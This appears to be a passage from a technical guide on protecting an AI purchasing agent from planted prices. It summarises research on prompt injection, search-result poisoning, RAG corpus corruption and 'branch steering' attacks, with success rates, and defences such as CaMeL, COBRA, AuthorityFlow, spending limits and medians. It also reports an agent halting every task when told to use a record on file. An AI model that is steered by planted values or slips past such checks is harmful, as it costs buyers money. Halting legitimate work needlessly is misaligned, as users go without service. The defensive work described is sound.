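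A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but gives less protection. If the tolerance were twice the measured error, it would be 60% for desks, and a seller could push an estimate of $3,000 up to $4,800 without failing the check. For such products, the company needs prices from outside sources, such as the median of several independent quotes, or a person who knows the market.

The model's stated range can help identify these products, but the developer should also check it against past purchases. If ranges that should contain the true price nine times out of ten contain it only six times, they are too narrow. When the model is confident but wrong, a check against its blind estimate may reject a genuine price and accept a false one.

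### Numbers that reach the blind call anyway

If a developer lets the model search the web to improve the blind estimate, the search may return the seller's page or others that repeat the same false price. The blind estimate might then be $188, only 1% below the agent's $190, and the check would pass. This could be worse than having no check, because the agreement looks like independent confirmation.

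The blind call should therefore have no search tool. If the developer also wants an estimate based on other sources, a separate call should produce it, and the program should log which pages each call opened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends that evaluations of multiple agents report how much the agents' evidence overlaps.

Numbers can also leak through the product description. If the agent reads the page before writing the prompt for the blind call, it may include the crossed-out price, or a clue such as "40% off" or a monthly payment. Such clues can reveal the number much as pronouns revealed a person's gender in Christian and Mazor's experiment. Saved notes can also leak numbers. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that an earlier score can stay in a model's context as a label on a revised document, the output of a previous stage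 or the result of an earlier self-evaluation.

To prevent leaks, the program can fill in a fixed form with fields such as material, dimensions and warranty, and leave out notes and free text. It shouldn't delete every number, since the model needs the dimensions. The seller may have written those fields, so a false warranty or an exaggerated description can still raise the blind estimate.

The developer can test for leaks by running the whole procedure 20 times with $300 on the page and 20 times with $100, and comparing the blind estimates. If the standard error is about $3, as in the earlier chair test, a difference of $10 or more would be strong evidence of a leak.

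### Real price changes

Sometimes the $190 is right. A new tariff or a steel shortage may have raised the price of chairs since the model's training ended. An agent that always keeps its blind estimate would then refuse every fair offer above $165. The program can't tell from the gap alone whether the price has changed or someone has planted a number.

The agent can check whether other products show the same gap. If the prices it finds are about 25% above the blind estimates for 40 kinds of furniture from many unrelated sellers, a general price rise is more likely than 40 separate deceptions. The developer can check this against the company's recent invoices and then adjust the blind estimates. If only one seller's chair shows the gap, a planted number becomes a more plausible explanation, though a new model or a better material could also account for it.

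The choice between keeping the $150 estimate and asking a person depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the seller quotes $200. If the fair price is still $150, buying 200 chairs would waste $10,000. If it has risen to $190, refusing would cost perhaps $1,000 in delays. If *p* is the probability that the higher price is false, the expected cost is $10,000 × *p* for buying and $1,000 × (1 − *p*) for refusing. If asking a person costs $50 and settles the question, it is the cheapest choice whenever *p* is between 0.5% and 95%.

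The person can be anchored too. If they see the agent's $190 first, it may influence their judgement of what the chair is worth. They should therefore read the description and write down their own estimate before they see the seller's page or either of the model's estimates.

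## Limiting what any one source can change

A blind estimate gives little protection when the model has little information about the product. The company can also limit its losses when planted numbers do shift the agent's estimate. The simplest ways to do this take a few lines of ordinary code, while others need more sources, a redesigned agent or a person's time.

### Spending limits

Suppose that before the agent starts, the company sets a limit of $170 per chair, including delivery, and the program that sends payments refuses any order above it, whatever the agent concludes. The planted market price of $300 raised the agent's own ceiling to $209, which on 200 chairs could cost $11,800 more than the fair price. With the limit, the extra cost can't exceed $4,000.

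The company has to set the limit, because an agent that has read the seller's page may propose one skewed towards the $300. The agent doesn't need to see the limit, since $170 is another number that could influence its estimate. A second limit should cover total monthly spending, or the agent could place several orders that are each within the first.

Users often don't think to state a limit. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called COBRA that, before reading any untrusted content, asks the user for any security-critical value it can't get from the request or an authorised source. It asked in 20 of 22 tests where such a value was missing, and in none of the 11 tests where the request was complete. In a follow-up with 11 tasks, it completed 10 when the user supplied the value. When the user told it to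 rely on a record on file instead, it stopped all 11 times, which was safe but left the tasks unfinished.

Zingrillo and colleagues point out that some checkout requests contain item codes but no total, so a program inspecting those requests can't enforce a limit on the total. A payment card with its own spending limit avoids this problem because the bank receives the amount.

A limit takes almost no work to run, though somebody has to update it when prices change. It doesn't catch overpayment at prices below $170, so a seller who guesses the limit can quote $169. If accepted prices in the log cluster just under the limit, sellers may have worked it out.

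### Totals and unit prices

Before paying, a program can add up the item prices, delivery and tax, subtract any discount, and compare the result with the total at checkout. In Shi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 missed inflated totals even with this rule in its prompt, although code can compare $30,000 with $36,000 using a single subtraction.

The same program can convert every offer to a delivered price per chair. A $150 chair with a $20 delivery charge then ranks behind a $160 chair with free delivery. If the program can't find a delivery charge, it should mark the cost as unknown, because treating it as zero would reward sellers who hide it.

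Most of the effort goes into reading the right fields from each shop's pages, and unfamiliar fees or loyalty discounts will cause some false alarms. The check also doesn't test whether the inputs are fair, so a chair priced at $300 on the product page and at checkout passes even if that price is unfair. The company can find out whether the check itself is failing by comparing the logged totals with its card statements. A difference means that the program read the wrong figure or didn't run.

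### Range checks and parsing

A range check discards implausibly high or low figures before the agent uses them. If the company's past invoices suggest that office chairs cost between $80 and $250, the program would discard a claimed market price of $300. It should not reduce the figure to $250 instead, because that would leave a false number in the agent's context.

A seller can respond by claiming $250. If the agent again moves 0.27 of the way towards the planted number, its estimate becomes $177 and its ceiling about $195, down from $209. A range of $120 to $190 would lower the ceiling to about $177, but would also reject genuine prices for better chairs. The check takes little effort, but it only reduces the shift. Many accepted figures close to the edge of the range are a sign that someone is aiming for it.

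Programs can also check how much a value has changed. In Yan and colleagues' test, the false price for Microsoft was about 60% below the real one, so a limit on daily price changes would have caught it. But that limit would also delay the agent in a real crash.

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, combine such checks with a filter. Before each tool call, the model specifies the data the call should return, its format and its logical constraints (an age between 0 and 120, for example). A model then extracts only that data from the result, and the rest never reaches the agent. Another step removes text that triggers tool calls.

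When Yu and colleagues used both steps, attacks with injected instructions succeeded less than 1% of the time, averaged over several conditions. But the agents completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Without any attack, Qwen3-32B's completion rate fell from 83.5% to 45.4% or 37.1%, depending on the order of the steps.

For the chair agent, parsing could remove a series number or a crossed-out price before either can influence its decision. Parsing should therefore help against irrelevant numbers, although this experiment didn't test that. It doesn't help against a false number in the expected place. Yu and colleagues give the example of a false email address for a doctor, which has the right format but sends the payment to the attacker. "Average market price: $240" would pass the same way. The extracting model can also make mistakes, such as returning a list price as the market price, so the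 log should keep the original page beside the extracted fields.

### The median of several quotes

A program can combine prices from several sources to limit the influence of each. If the agent collects quotes of $145, $150, $155, $160 and $300, the mean is $182, which gives a ceiling of about $200. The median, the middle value when the quotes are in order, is $155, and it would still be $155 if the highest quote were $3,000.

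If three of the five quotes are honest, at $145, $150 and $155, and two are false, both at $300, the median is still $155. If a third quote is also falsely set to $300, the median becomes $300. As long as false quotes are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest ones.

But that range may be wide. If the honest quotes for a desk are $1,100, $1,500 and $1,900, two false quotes of $3,000 move the median from $1,500 to $1,900. The median has worked as intended, but the company could still pay $400 too much. The median protects best when honest sellers roughly agree.

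A program should calculate the median, because a model that reads all five quotes may shift towards the $300.

Finding five comparable offers takes time, and there may not be five for a custom desk. Logging the mean as well as the median is useful because a large gap between them suggests that one or two quotes are unusual. The company can then look at those quotes, even though they had little effect on the result. But if most of the quotes are false, there may be no gap.

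### Copies and common owners

One source can shift the median if other sites copy its price, so the number of independent sources matters more than the number of quotes. Suppose one seller claims a market price of $300 and two comparison sites copy it. The agent finds $145, $150, $300, $300 and $300, and the median is $300. If the program counts the three $300 quotes as one source, the prices are $145, $150 and $300, and the median is $150.

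A program can easily find exact copies, but a seller who owns three sites can publish a different price on each, such as $285, $300 and $310. With the same two honest quotes, the median is $285. The company would have to compare the sites' registered owners, payment accounts, contact details or product photos to group them, and a careful owner can disguise most of those. It may be easier to choose the sources in advance, for example five established suppliers with separate owners, than to judge whatever a search returns.

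Attackers can also manipulate search results. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes how an attacker can publish a page that repeats terms from a likely query, so that it enters the top results and displaces legitimate evidence. A seller who gets three such pages into the agent's top five results controls most of those results, even if a hundred honest pages exist.

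Several new sites that agree on an unusual price are more suspicious than a single site with an unusual price, so for each quote, the log should include the page's owner and the date the page first appeared.

### Answering from each document separately

Some retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems go further and keep the documents apart while the model reads them. In RAG, a program finds relevant documents and gives them to a model along with the question. An ordinary RAG system puts all the documents in one context, where a single false passage can influence the whole answer.

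The approach started with RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question separately from each passage. A program extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword at most once per answer and keeps the common ones. The model then writes the final answer from those keywords, without seeing the passages again. A corrupted passage can therefore add at most one to any keyword's count.

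This makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe. In the simplest version, for multiple-choice questions, the program takes a vote among the passages. If six harmless passages support one answer and two support another, one malicious passage can't change the winner. RobustRAG, using Mistral-7B to write free-form answers, was right on 71% of one set of news questions without an attack. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer whatever a single malicious passage contained.

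The guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. Most of the tests had one malicious passage in ten, and the guarantee disappeared when five of the ten were malicious. Honest passages that don't answer the question don't count. If seven of ten pages don't mention the price of the chair, two pages with a false price are a majority of the remaining three.

*ReliabilityRAG*, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), also gets a separate answer from each document. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and a program looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If there are several such sets, it prefers documents that the search engine ranked higher. The main guarantee requires that at most one fifth of the documents are corrupted, that the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction, and that there are enough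 documents. If the second model made no mistakes, the method would work with any minority of corrupted documents.

Shen and colleagues trust search rankings to some extent because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation, but Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker can change them. For products, the second view seems safer because sellers have a strong motive to push their pages up the results.

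Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, combine subsets of documents instead of separate answers. Their program represents each subset as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and chooses one that lies close to more than half of the others. This requires subsets without any corrupted document to be a majority of all subsets:

C(K − e, n) > ½ × C(K, n),

where K is the number of documents, e the number of corrupted ones, n the size of each subset, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten documents and subsets of two, there are 45 subsets. Two corrupted documents leave 28 clean ones, which is enough, but three leave only 21. With subsets of three, even two corrupted documents are too many, since only 56 of the 120 subsets are clean.

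Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate in one test where 20% of the retrieved texts were poisoned. But their guarantee limits how far the meaning of the combined text can shift, which isn't the same as limiting how far a price can shift. Two sentences that are identical except that the price is $150 in one and $300 in the other may have very similar representations.

In a simpler method, the chair agent makes a separate model call for each page, asking for a fair price based on that page alone, and a program takes the median of the answers. A planted number then influences only the estimate from its own page. This takes more computing time (RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG). The guarantees also depend on how many documents an attacker controls, which the buyer doesn't know. The company should log the answer from each page and the number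 of pages without a usable answer, because a median of three answers is much easier to manipulate than a median of ten.

### A precedent from automated lending

Automated lending markets on blockchains have already lost money to manipulated numbers. In these markets, a program lends against collateral, using a price feed called an oracle to value it. Like a buying agent, the program acts on a figure that outsiders can influence.

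In October 2022, a trader exploited this on the platform Mango Markets. According to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which sued in January 2023, the trader bought large amounts of the platform's token on three exchanges that supplied prices to its oracle. The token's price rose more than tenfold within about half an hour. The trader then used the inflated positions on the platform as collateral to withdraw more than $110 million. A jury convicted the trader in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdicts in 2025, ruling among other things that prosecutors hadn't proved that the trader made a false statement to the platform.

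The oracle had three sources, but one person could move the prices from all of them at once. The prices came from real trades, so checking them against the exchanges' records would have found nothing wrong.

One common defence is a time-weighted average price, which the exchange Uniswap built into its second version in 2020. Suppose a price is normally $150 and someone pushes it to $1,500 for 30 minutes. The one-hour average is then $825, while the 24-hour average is about $178. The lending platform Maker used the median of many price feeds and delayed each new price by an hour, so people had time to react to a false one.

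Averaging makes the system slower to respond to real changes. If the price suddenly halves to $75, the 24-hour average is still $112.50 twelve hours later, and the platform may keep lending against collateral that has lost half its value.

A company could similarly save the price of a chair every day and use the median of the past 30 days. A seller would then have to keep up a false price for more than two weeks to control the median. But this defence is weaker on a web page than on an exchange, where a trader has to keep buying to hold up a price. A seller can leave a false list price on a page for a year at no cost. In the log, a false price kept up for that long looks like an ordinary price rise, except that other sellers' prices don't rise too.

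### Recording where each value came from

Provenance is the record of which source each value came from and who could have written it. For a claimed market price of $240, the record might contain the page, the time, the seller's name and the sentence with the figure. A program can then apply a rule such as "a seller's own page can't determine the market price", which it couldn't do with only the number 240.

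In their June 2026 survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it. A planted number in an agent's memory can lead to a purchase without being good evidence for that decision. A record that covers only influence or only support can miss the problem.

The survey also distinguishes links by how they came to exist. The agent's software can log that a page was in the context, but finding out whether the price on the page changed the estimate requires repeating the run without the price or analysing it in another way. The weakest links are the ones the agent declares itself. A model can cite a page it didn't use, so an agent's statement that it based its estimate on a trade magazine doesn't show that it did.

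Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, tested a defence of this kind called AuthorityFlow. It works in three steps:

1. It divides tool results into parts with a single origin, and decides from the user's request which facts each part may determine. It fixes these permissions before it checks any values.
2. When the agent is about to call a tool, AuthorityFlow traces each input, such as an amount or a recipient, back to the text it came from.
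3. It allows the call only if that text supports the value and has permission to determine it.

In 144 attack cases with Qwen3.6-27B, false values reached the final tool call 93.06% of the time without a defence and 9.03% of the time with AuthorityFlow. When AuthorityFlow ran without its permission check, the rate was 62.50%. Established defences against injected instructions did much worse than the full AuthorityFlow, and three of them had rates of 69% to 79%.

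AuthorityFlow reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 90.28% to 82.64%. Under attack, the agent completed only 27.08% of tasks, because blocking a false value doesn't supply the right one. Adding a repair step raised that rate to 58.33%.

The method suits a bank account or delivery address, where one source clearly has the authority to supply the value. A fair price usually has no such source. If the company authorizes a trade magazine to supply the price and the magazine is wrong, the wrong price still passes every check. An attacker who can forge trusted data, as Choi and colleagues did, may also get a false value through.

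A value with no source in the log is a warning sign, as is one whose only source is the agent's own earlier text. The company should store the log where the agent and its tools can't edit it, because the survey by Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evident records in the descriptions of the systems it covered.

### Separating the plan from the data

Some designs prevent text on a web page from changing what an agent does. In CaMeL, published in 2025, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. A second model reads web pages and other untrusted content, but it can't call tools or change the plan. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where data came from and checks security policies before each tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests.

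The plan for the chairs might be to read the quote, read the market price, and place the order if the quote is at most 1.1 times the market price. If a page contains an instruction to also buy ten desks, the software doesn't buy them, because the plan has no such step. But if the page gives a false market price of $240, the second model correctly reports $240, a quote of $200 meets the condition, and the software places an order that the plan allows.

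Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain this limit in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, where they adapt CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. Separating the models guarantees which actions can run and under what conditions, but not the values that decide those conditions or fill in the details of an action. They use the term "branch steering" for an attack that exploits this gap to send the agent down a branch the plan already contains.

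The attack usually succeeds against a plan without further limits. In 74 tests by Zingrillo and colleagues, false content caused the harmful outcome 87.8% of the time with Foerster and colleagues' agent and 90.5% with an ordinary agent. COBRA also limits where each branch can send requests and what values those requests can contain. It blocked all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and kept 97% of the other agent's performance on tasks without an attack.

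COBRA limits the effect of a false value but doesn't check whether values are true. If the user authorises up to $170 per chair, COBRA can block an order at $209, but a false market price can still lead to an order at $169. A model also writes the limits, and it made mistakes in 2 of 30 hand-checked cases, setting one limit too strictly and the other too loosely.

CaMeL's own policies can be stricter. In Wang and colleagues' tests of AuthorityFlow, CaMeL with policies let false values through 0.69% of the time, but it completed only 43.75% of ordinary tasks. Foerster and colleagues left out such policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. That omission helps explain why their agent did so much worse.

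Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, list what remains unprotected as "judgment integrity". Their condition is

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the data the agent has to read, and δ added content that doesn't change the correct answer. They conclude that CaMeL doesn't enforce this. A series number of 300 is a clear example of δ. A false market price is harder to classify, because even a careful reader might give it some weight.

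The drawbacks of these designs are that someone has to rebuild the agent and that a plan written in advance can't foresee every page. On 361 computer tasks, the model Sonnet-5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% inside COBRA. When a false value gets through, the log shows a normal run in which every step was allowed. To find such cases, the company has to log the value that decided each branch and later compare it with prices from other sources.

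### Approval by a person

The last option is to have a person approve any order above a set amount. At $50 per review, a company with 1,000 orders a year would pay $50,000 to check them all. If only 40 orders exceed $20,000, checking those costs $2,000.

A threshold leaves small orders unprotected. A seller who overcharges by $300 on each of 100 small orders gains as much as one who overcharges by $30,000 on a single large order. An agent could also split a $30,000 order into two $15,000 orders, perhaps only because the seller offers a discount for doing so. The threshold should therefore apply to the monthly total for each supplier. Many orders just below the threshold are a reason to look more closely.

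The reviewer needs to see the original quote, the recomputed total, the source of each price and what the company paid last time. If they see only the agent's summary, they may approve the agent's mistake. Even with the right information, people who approve hundreds of orders may stop reading them, and the log will then show approvals within seconds and almost no refusals. The company can test for this by occasionally adding an order it knows is overpriced, with payment disabled, and checking whether the reviewer rejects it.
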